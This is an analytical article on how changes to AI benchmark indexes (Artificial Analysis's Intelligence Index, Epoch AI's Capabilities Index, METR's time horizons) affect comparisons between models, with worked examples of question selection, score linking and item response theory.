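Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the best, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 and was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gave both models' scores on three of the tests it had added or revised. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives Kimi's score on a fourth, FrontierCode.

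| Test | Weight | Questions | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Public | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Public | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Private | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | Private | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | 50% | Mixed | | | About 0.5 points |

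Half of the index therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap. On those four tests Opus 5.5 leads by an average of 23 percentage points, weighted by their shares of the index. The tests that previously held that half of the weight must have separated the models much less. If the same two models set the 3-point gap, and their gap on AA-Omniscience stayed about the same, the old half contributed only about 2.5 points. That is an average lead of 5 percentage points. (Rounding in the published totals could move the 2.5 up or down by two.)

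杨 said the gap widened because the index replaced most public questions with private ones and gave agent tasks more weight. The first explanation overstates the change. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60% of the index, entirely because of FrontierCode. That test contributes 3.1 points to the gap, so its privacy can explain at most about a third of the gap's nine-point increase. It probably explains less, because FrontierCode is also hard, with a best score of 46% at launch.

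Kimi's results partly fit the suspicion that open models do better on questions their developers can see. In coding, it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public, and was 20 points behind on FrontierCode. But its largest deficit is on HLE-Diamond, which is public and draws on questions that have been online since 2025. Terminal-Bench-Science is weaker evidence either way, because it is a first release and developers have probably had little time to train on it.

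Harder tests and different kinds of work seem to be the main cause, but the image questions in HLE-Diamond could also lower some open models' scores. Artificial Analysis had used only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that every model could take the same test. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. A model that can't read images receives only the text of those questions and is still scored out of 1,000, so it could lose up to 27 percentage points on the test, or 2.7 index points.

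The choice of models affects the size of the gap even more, but in the other direction. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 27 October. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5. Counting Kimi as open made the gap 14 points smaller, so its inclusion cannot explain why the gap widened. The 26-point figure was right for a company choosing a model to install on 27 October, but it may have been out of date within about a week because, according to 杨, Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights by 4 November.

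### Why a point is not a fixed unit

An index point is one hundredth of the maximum total. The improvement a model needs to gain a point depends on the tests. Two models that score 92% and 89% on an easy test might score 60% and 30% on a difficult one, so they would be 3 points apart on an index built on the easy test and 30 points apart on one built on the difficult test.

Version 5 also widened the gaps between different settings of a single model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its maximum effort setting than at its lowest under version 4.3, and 20 points higher under version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference grew from 20 points to 29. Because the first gap doubled and the second grew by less than half, no single factor converts old gaps into new ones. If the gap between Kimi and the leader had stretched at similar rates, it would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and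 6. The remaining 6 to 8 points would then reflect Kimi's particular weakness on the new tests. This estimate is rough because the scale may not have stretched evenly.

The same problem affects any history of the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5. In June, under version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best open models at 44 and Claude Fable 5 at 60, a gap of 16. A chart of the published gaps would show 6, 16, 3 and 12 points, as if open models had fallen far behind, almost caught up and fallen behind again within seven months. New models account for some of these changes, but the switch to version 4.1 alone doubled Kimi K2.6's deficit to GPT-5.5.

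Expressing the gap as time avoids some of this. Epoch AI reports that on its own index, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An analyst calculates such a lag by finding the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Stretching the scale would not change that date as long as the models stayed in the same order.

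### Choosing questions by their results

The CritPt team had revised its 70 physics problems to correct errors and unclear wording. Artificial Analysis then ran them with a code tool and left 30 out of the index because seven leading models had each solved all 30 on all five attempts. The remaining 40 are the hard subset. Dropping the others makes sense for comparing those seven models, since problems they all solve every time cannot distinguish them.

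The choice can favour a model outside the seven. Suppose models X and Y each solve 50 of the 70 problems, and only X was among the seven:

| Model | All 70 problems | The 30 dropped | The 40 kept | Score on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| Y | 50 | 25 | 25 | 62.5% |

The two models tie on the full test, but Y leads by 12.5 percentage points on the subset because its five failures on the easier problems no longer count. At a 10% weight, that lead amounts to 1.25 index points, more than the one point that separated Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index.

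The subset score is still correct, since both models face the same 40 problems and Y solved more of them. It is a fair measure of success on hard problems but a poor substitute for the score on all 70. X and Y have invented scores, so the example does not show that any real model has gained in this way. In practice, a model that misses problems the leaders always solve will usually miss more of the hard ones too.

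The selection probably had the opposite effect for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi scored 45% on the subset (18 of 40 problems), and Opus 5.5 scored 61% (about 24). If both had also solved all 30 dropped problems, they would have scored 69% and 78% on the full test. Leaving out the easy problems would then have widened the gap between them from 9 to 16 percentage points, and their gap in the index by 0.7 points. For the selection to make no difference, Kimi would have had to miss about five of the 30 while Opus solved them all.

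Anyone with a model's scores on both versions can check this, because Artificial Analysis also reports results for all 70 problems. If F is the score on the full test and S the score on the subset, the score on the dropped problems is

(70F − 40S)/30

Luck introduces a smaller bias against the seven models if Artificial Analysis scored them on the same runs that it used to choose the problems. If each model has a 98% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, there is a 49% chance that all 35 attempts succeed and the problem leaves the subset. If at least one attempt fails, the problem stays, and the seven models' average on it in those runs would be about 96%. An eighth model of equal ability would still average 98%. Even ten such problems in the subset would lower the seven models' scores by only about 0.05 index points.

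Humanity's Last Exam may have a larger bias against the models used to select its questions, and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of the same questions, would probably share it. Version 5 also removed the saturated questions from AA-Omniscience. Models' net scores on it fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a minority of models fell much further than the rest.

The hard subset's name can mislead readers, because models score higher on it than on the original test. The Decoder reported that the best model solved 9.1% of CritPt's problems when the first results came out. A year later the best score on the original was 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, while Astra had scored 72% on the hard subset. Adding the code tool and correcting problems evidently raised scores much more than removing easy problems lowered them. A gap of 36 percentage points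 is worth about 3.6 index points, which may explain much of Astra's rise from 53 in September to 57 under version 5.

### The regrading in version 5.0.1

In November CritPt improved its grading program, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model's answers and changed the version number to 5.0.1. Each problem in the subset is worth a quarter of an index point, so a model credited with two more problems would have gained half a point. The version history does not give the size of the changes. A score copied in late October may therefore be slightly out of date, though a large shift seems unlikely from this test alone.

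The regrading did not change which 40 problems were in the subset, because the list is fixed. If the old grader wrongly rejected a correct answer from one of the seven models, that error could have kept an easy problem in the subset. The problem would remain there after the regrading, even if all seven models then had perfect results on it.

By 28 November, Artificial Analysis had replaced version 5.0.1 with version 5.0.2 on its site. The site also listed Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated checking programs.

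### Models without a version 5 score

Artificial Analysis has to run the new tests on each old model, and many still lacked a version 5 score soon after the launch. On 2 November, Raschka's (2026) gallery of model architectures had 110 entries. Of these, 87 had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a version 5 total.

Raschka marks the other models N/A, even those that had a score under version 4.3.2. He keeps the older scores in a separate field and lets visitors rank the gallery by either version. This avoids mixing two scales in one column, but models without a score go to the bottom, so a visitor who sorts by version 5 could mistake an untested model for a weak one. Some of the 15 totals may also be estimates, because Raschka copies the operator's estimate when a model's tests are pending.

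Six days is a short time to rerun old models, so many of the gaps may have been temporary, but the amount of work makes it unlikely that all of them were. Excluding AA-Omniscience, the new and revised tests require about 1,950 attempts per model, and some allow up to 1,000 steps per attempt. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* listed 644 models in September, apparently counting each effort setting as a separate model. Testing all of them would take about 1.26 million attempts. The site's charts showed only 24 of those models by default, so most visitors would not notice if an older one never received a new score.

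Artificial Analysis is clearer about running old tests on new models than about running new tests on older models. In its methodology, it commits to running GPQA and τ³-Banking on new releases, although neither is still in the index. It also ran the original CritPt on Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after version 5. Readers can use these results to compare old and new models directly, although GPQA no longer separates the best ones. For the tests added in version 5, the version history gives names and weights but no rule for which older models to test, and the launch announcement gives no date for finishing those runs.

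Epoch AI has published a more specific rule for one correction. In January 2026 it found faults in two problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics test. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. The other was in the wording of a problem, so Epoch reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two of them solved the corrected problem. Epoch did not rerun the weaker models, so their scores could be slightly too low, but readers can identify them from the published threshold.

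No such rule can help with withdrawn models. Google has withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which tied for first place under version 3.0, so no one outside the company can now run it on Terminal-Bench-Science or FrontierCode 2.0. But anyone who kept the files of an old open-weight model can still test it.

The missing scores also make it harder to measure lags in months. To say that Kimi K3.1 Pro was four months behind on version 5, an analyst would need version 5 scores for that summer's closed models. If Artificial Analysis reran only the models that people still used, the first closed model to reach Kimi's level might be missing, and the lag would then look shorter than it was. For charts over time, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index, a separate statistical estimate that the company launched on the same day as version 5.

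## 2025 and 2026: methods for keeping one scale across versions

No table can accurately convert old scores on the Artificial Analysis index into new ones, because models with the same old score can have different new scores. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 under version 4.1.1, but under version 4.3 Astra scored 53 and Sol 47. A table could give only one new value for 61, and the best compromise, 50, would be three points off for both models.

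Rounding can't fully explain this. Claude Opus 5 went from 63 to 51 while Astra went from 61 to 53, so a table that fit all three models would have to give a lower new score for a higher old one. Rounding could explain only the gap between the two models that scored 61. Their unrounded scores could differ by almost a point, so a very steep table might turn the lower one into 47 and the higher one into 53.

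A conversion can still be right on average. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Astra and Sol fell by 13, 12, 8 and 14 points between the two versions, an average of 11.75 points with a standard error of about 1.3. However, the individual falls have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a converted score for a single model would often be wrong by two or three points. That may be accurate enough for studying how models in general have improved, but not for choosing between two models near the top of the index, where one point separated first and second place in version 5.

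### Shared questions and shared test-takers

Exam boards have the same problem because they change the questions every year but want scores to stay comparable. They solve it by linking, which statistically places scores from different tests on one scale. One way to link tests is to repeat some questions. The blogger datamager describes how the SAT, an American college entrance exam, reuses a small set of anchor questions whose difficulty is already known. If this year's students match last year's on the anchor questions but do worse on the rest, the new questions are harder. The other way is to have one group of people take both tests.

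Linking two versions of a test by giving both to the same test-takers works well for AI, because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas a student learns something from the first exam before sitting the second. Linking them with anchor questions, which appear in both versions, is riskier. Exam boards can keep their anchor questions secret, but questions that stay in use for years on a public AI test tend to end up in training data. Newer models would then do too well on the anchor questions, which would make the new questions look harder than they are and inflate the newer models' scores.

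Both methods assume that the two tests measure the same ability. A class's marks in physics and French could provide a table for converting one to the other, but a class of physicists would produce a different table from a class of linguists. Similarly, Astra's scores imply a different conversion from version 4.1.1 to version 4.3 than Sol's do.

Linking usually uses item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models relating people's answers to a trait that can't be observed directly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. If that holds, the estimated gap between two test-takers does not depend on which questions they answered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this test-free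 measurement and lists abilities with several dimensions among the caveats.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, added a Rasch model to Stanford's HELM. On one dataset, Civil Comments, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with plain average scores and ranked the models identically. The extra statistics therefore make little difference when every model answers every question, but become useful when models have answered different questions, as happens whenever an operator changes its tests.

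### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-documented index of this kind for AI is Epoch AI's, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. It treats each whole test as a single item:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the difficulty of test b on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty has an expected score of 50%. α_b is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together from the test scores, without using release dates or computing power.

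Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models with an ECI near 145, but it is nearly useless for comparing models at 170 and 175, since both should score above 99%.

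This flattening allows Epoch AI to keep saturated tests. Under its assumptions about noise, the information a score gives about a model's capability is roughly proportional to α_b² × p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.029 at 97%, a test on which the leaders score 97% has about a ninth of its full influence on their ratings. It still strongly influences the ratings of weaker, older models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, confirms that the index includes GSM8K, MMLU and other old tests to extend the scale backwards. By contrast, an operator using fixed weights must either remove a saturated test or let it take up weight without separating the leaders.

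The test scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a point, so this statistical model needs two fixed values. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. A Bradley–Terry rating needs only one fixed value, because the 400 in its formula already sets the size of a point. Ho and colleagues gave a reading test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

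### A worked link between two tests

Suppose four models have these scores, and that M and N are the anchors, fixed at 130 and 150:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 27% | Not run | To be estimated |
| M | 50% | 5% | 130 |
| N | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| P | Not run | 81% | To be estimated |

The calculation is easier with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turn the formula into a straight line, α(C − D). On the old test, M has log-odds of 0, so the test's difficulty equals M's capability, 130. N is 20 capability points higher and has log-odds of 2.0, so the slope α is 0.1. L has log-odds of −1.0, so its capability is 10 points below the test's difficulty, at 120.

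On the new test, M has log-odds of −2.94 and N has 0, so the slope is 0.147 and the difficulty is 150. P's log-odds are 1.45, so its capability is 150 + 1.45/0.147, or about 160. P is about 40 points ahead of L, although the two models have no test in common. The formula also predicts that L would score about 1% on the new test and P about 95% on the old one, so neither test alone would have measured the gap well.

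The result depends heavily on M and N. If N's developer had trained it for the kind of work in the new test, N might have scored 60% there instead of 50%. The new test would then look easier, with a difficulty of 147.6 and a slope of 0.168, and P's capability would come out at 156, four points lower, because of another model's training. Any other model with the same score that had taken only the new test would also lose four points. Using many shared models from different developers reduces this problem, since one model's odd results matter less.

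There can also be too few results linking two sets of tests to put their scores on one scale. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many internal tests. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's ECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same method.

### How firm an ECI score is

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-test combinations. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 tests and 264 models. A model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI adjusts for guessing and known faults in the questions. In the first edition of FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in tiers 1 to 3. The highest attainable score was therefore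 57%, so Epoch AI counts a raw score of 40% as 70%.

Epoch AI treats the corrected edition of FrontierMath as a separate test. If a model has taken both editions, the index uses only its score on the new one. This avoids counting nearly the same problems twice, but no model's scores then link the two editions directly, so they can be linked only through the other tests in the index.

Each published ECI comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. In an earlier release, reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals were about as wide in September 2026, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 on this index was weak evidence that Astra was more capable. Overlapping intervals do not settle which model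 is more capable, because some of the error is common to both and cancels out in a comparison. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* lists direct comparison between models as one benefit of the current method, which replaced the original least-squares fit.

A model's ECI can change without any new results for that model, because every new score enters one joint calculation. Epoch AI warns that values "may shift slightly" for this reason but gives no typical size. The shifts can be larger for leading models because two anchors set the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose a leading model is 1.8 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is before rescaling. Its ECI is 130 + 1.8 × 20, or 166. If a new test raises the estimate of GPT-5's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5% and changes no other estimates, the leading model's ECI drops to 164.3.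 A model halfway between the anchors would lose about half a point.

New tests may cause another kind of drift. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them and most scores sit on the flat part of the curve. A model that does well on such a test could get too much credit at first and lose some of it once other models catch up. An ECI score should therefore be quoted with its date, just as an Artificial Analysis score should be with its version. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep the anchors, but Epoch AI has since said that it may revisit them.

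### When ability has more than one dimension

Under Epoch AI's formula, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every test, so no weighting of the tests could reverse the expected order of two models. If a single number describes each model's capability, Opus 5 and Astra could have changed places in September only because of noise in the test results.

Some of the misfits look more systematic than that. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with those their formula predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. If an operator replaced an image test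 with a coding test, a linked scale would adjust for the difference in difficulty but still favour Claude.

A single number does capture a good deal. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the length of task that models could complete, as estimated by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual tests that had enough data. (Repeating the check today would be partly circular, because Epoch AI has added METR's estimates to the index.)

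A single score works less well for safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety tests across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model can be strict about refusals and still be untruthful. If a leaderboard operator replaced a refusal test with a truthfulness test, adjusting for difficulty would not make the old and new scores comparable, because the tests measure different things.

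One remedy is to estimate several abilities separately. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit AI institute Ai2, examines individual questions to find out which abilities a test measures. Separate estimates describe each model more fully, but an operator that wants a single ranking still has to decide how much each ability counts, which brings back the argument about weights.

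### The Progress Index

The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched with version 5, is also a linked scale. The company describes it as an item-response estimate on one scale "so models released years apart can be compared", and bases it on results from its own tests. On its trends page, Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for charts of progress by country and of open models against closed ones, while the Intelligence Index remains the measure for comparing current models. This lets the company keep updating the tests in the Intelligence Index without breaking the history in the Progress Index.

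It is harder to judge how well the new scale works, because neither the trends page nor the Artificial Analysis launch announcement gives the formula, the list of tests, the anchors or a margin of error. Neither explains what happens to old scores when a new test is added. If Artificial Analysis recalculates the whole history each time, as Epoch AI does, a Progress Index score copied in November 2026 may not match the one shown for the same model a year later. If it freezes old scores, they will stay the same but will not reflect later evidence about how hard the tests were.

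Some of the charts still depend on the version of the Intelligence Index. One shows how the cost of reaching a fixed level on the Progress Index has changed, but measures that cost in dollars per Intelligence Index task. New tests can change the cost per task even if prices stay the same, as happened with Astra in September. Unless Artificial Analysis recalculates the old costs using the new tasks, the chart's unit of cost changes over time. A companion chart avoids this by using the price per million output tokens.

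Researchers outside the company have also linked its versions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats each test in each version as a separate item and links the items through the models they have in common. GPT-4o from May 2024 is especially useful because it has results on 17 items between 2024 and 2026. The researchers compare saved copies of the scores to infer when a test changed. They start a new item when more than half of the models in both copies have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point.

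That rule could miss changes that affect only a few models. The median fall on AA-Omniscience in version 5 was only 0.6 points, so under the rule the old and new net scores would count as results on the same test, even though some models lost much more than a point.

The choice of tests used for linking can also change the distances between models while barely changing their order, so a linked scale may rank models reliably and still give a poor estimate of how far apart they are. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a linked scale to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling for a given level of quality. Its main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, or a fall of about 52%. Leaving out tests with signs of contamination produced a ranking that correlated at 0.998 with the original, but moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points a year. That change would make the annual fall about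 21% or 70%, depending on its direction.

### METR's new estimates for old models

METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Minutes are easier to interpret than index points, but the estimate still depends on the tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it used to run the tests, with Inspect, and then retested 14 of its 33 models.

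| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

GPT-5's time horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 under version 1.0 and 61 times under version 1.1. METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 came from version 1.0, some in revised form. This overlap makes such large changes more surprising.

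Since 2023, the estimated doubling time for the time horizon of leading models also changed, from 165 days under version 1.0 to 131 days under version 1.1. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is limited reassurance because METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both calculations. These are the earliest points on the chart, so they strongly affect the slope of the line.

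METR left out 19 models because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the testing software or had been far behind the leaders when they came out. Readers who fill those gaps with old figures can get the order wrong. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 has only a version 1.0 estimate of 114 minutes, which looks slightly worse than o3's new estimate of 121 minutes. Under version 1.0, Opus 4.1 was ahead, because o3's estimate was 94 minutes.

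METR did more than most operators to separate the effects of its two changes. It ran three models on both sets of tasks with both programs. The results for o3, in minutes, were:

| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The choice of software made almost no difference with the new tasks, but with the old ones, Inspect lowered o3's estimate by 16 minutes, and METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria. The new tasks raised o3's estimate under both programs, which supports METR's view that the tasks mattered more than the software. The intervals are wide, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Artificial Analysis changed the Terminal-Bench tasks and their harness together in September, and a comparison like this would have shown how much each change contributed.

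The version 1.1 estimates also changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. A 20% reduction would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, below its version 1.0 estimate. METR adds that modelling choices matter more as its tasks become saturated. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

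### Archives, overlap periods and reference models

An operator can preserve some comparisons without a statistical model. The easiest way is to keep a frozen archive of the old table, as Hugging Face did for both versions of its leaderboard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the 1.0 and 1.1 estimates on one page, with the analysis code and raw data. An archive keeps old models comparable with one another but doesn't include newer ones. METR's version 1.0 estimates stop in November 2025, so they don't show how a 2026 model would have done on the original tasks.

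An overlap period temporarily solves that problem. During this period, the operator runs every new model on both versions and publishes both scores. This method does not assume that the tests measure one ability, because readers can see when a model does well on one version and badly on the other. If Artificial Analysis had kept publishing version 4.1.1 totals until the end of 2026, readers could have compared each autumn release with Astra's original score of 61.

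The drawback is that the operator has to run two sets of tests, and the older set becomes less informative as models improve. Operators therefore tend to keep only parts of it. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench and GDPval-AA on new models, although neither is in the index. It has retired MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 from active reporting. A model released now can therefore have results on some of the old tests without a complete score under version 3.0.

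The third option is to run a fixed group of old models on every new version and use the average change in their scores to measure how far the scale has moved. Version 5 requires about 1,800 attempts per model on its new and revised tests, not counting AA-Omniscience or the 30 CritPt problems left out of the index. Running 20 reference models would take about 36,000 attempts, or 3% of the number needed for all 644 models on the site. If the changes vary as much as they did among the four models in September, the average for 16 reference models would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, half that for four. The gain in precision would be smaller if most of the models came from the same few companies, because their strengths and weaknesses would be similar.

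The reference models would also need to cover a wide range of ability. If they are all old, weak models that score near zero on a new test, they cannot show how higher scores on that test compare with scores on the old one. The operator would therefore have to add stronger models over time and keep some of the earlier ones as a link. Models with downloadable weights are the safest choice because a company can withdraw any others. Even a good group gives only the average change, so it would not have predicted that Sol would fall by 14 points and Astra by 8.

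Item response theory could make these reruns cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of their safety tests, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. The saving would probably be much smaller on a test such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has only 66 tasks. They also showed that the method can detect when a company has changed a model without changing its name. An operator could use this to check its reference models, because an undisclosed change to one of them would look like a change in test difficulty.
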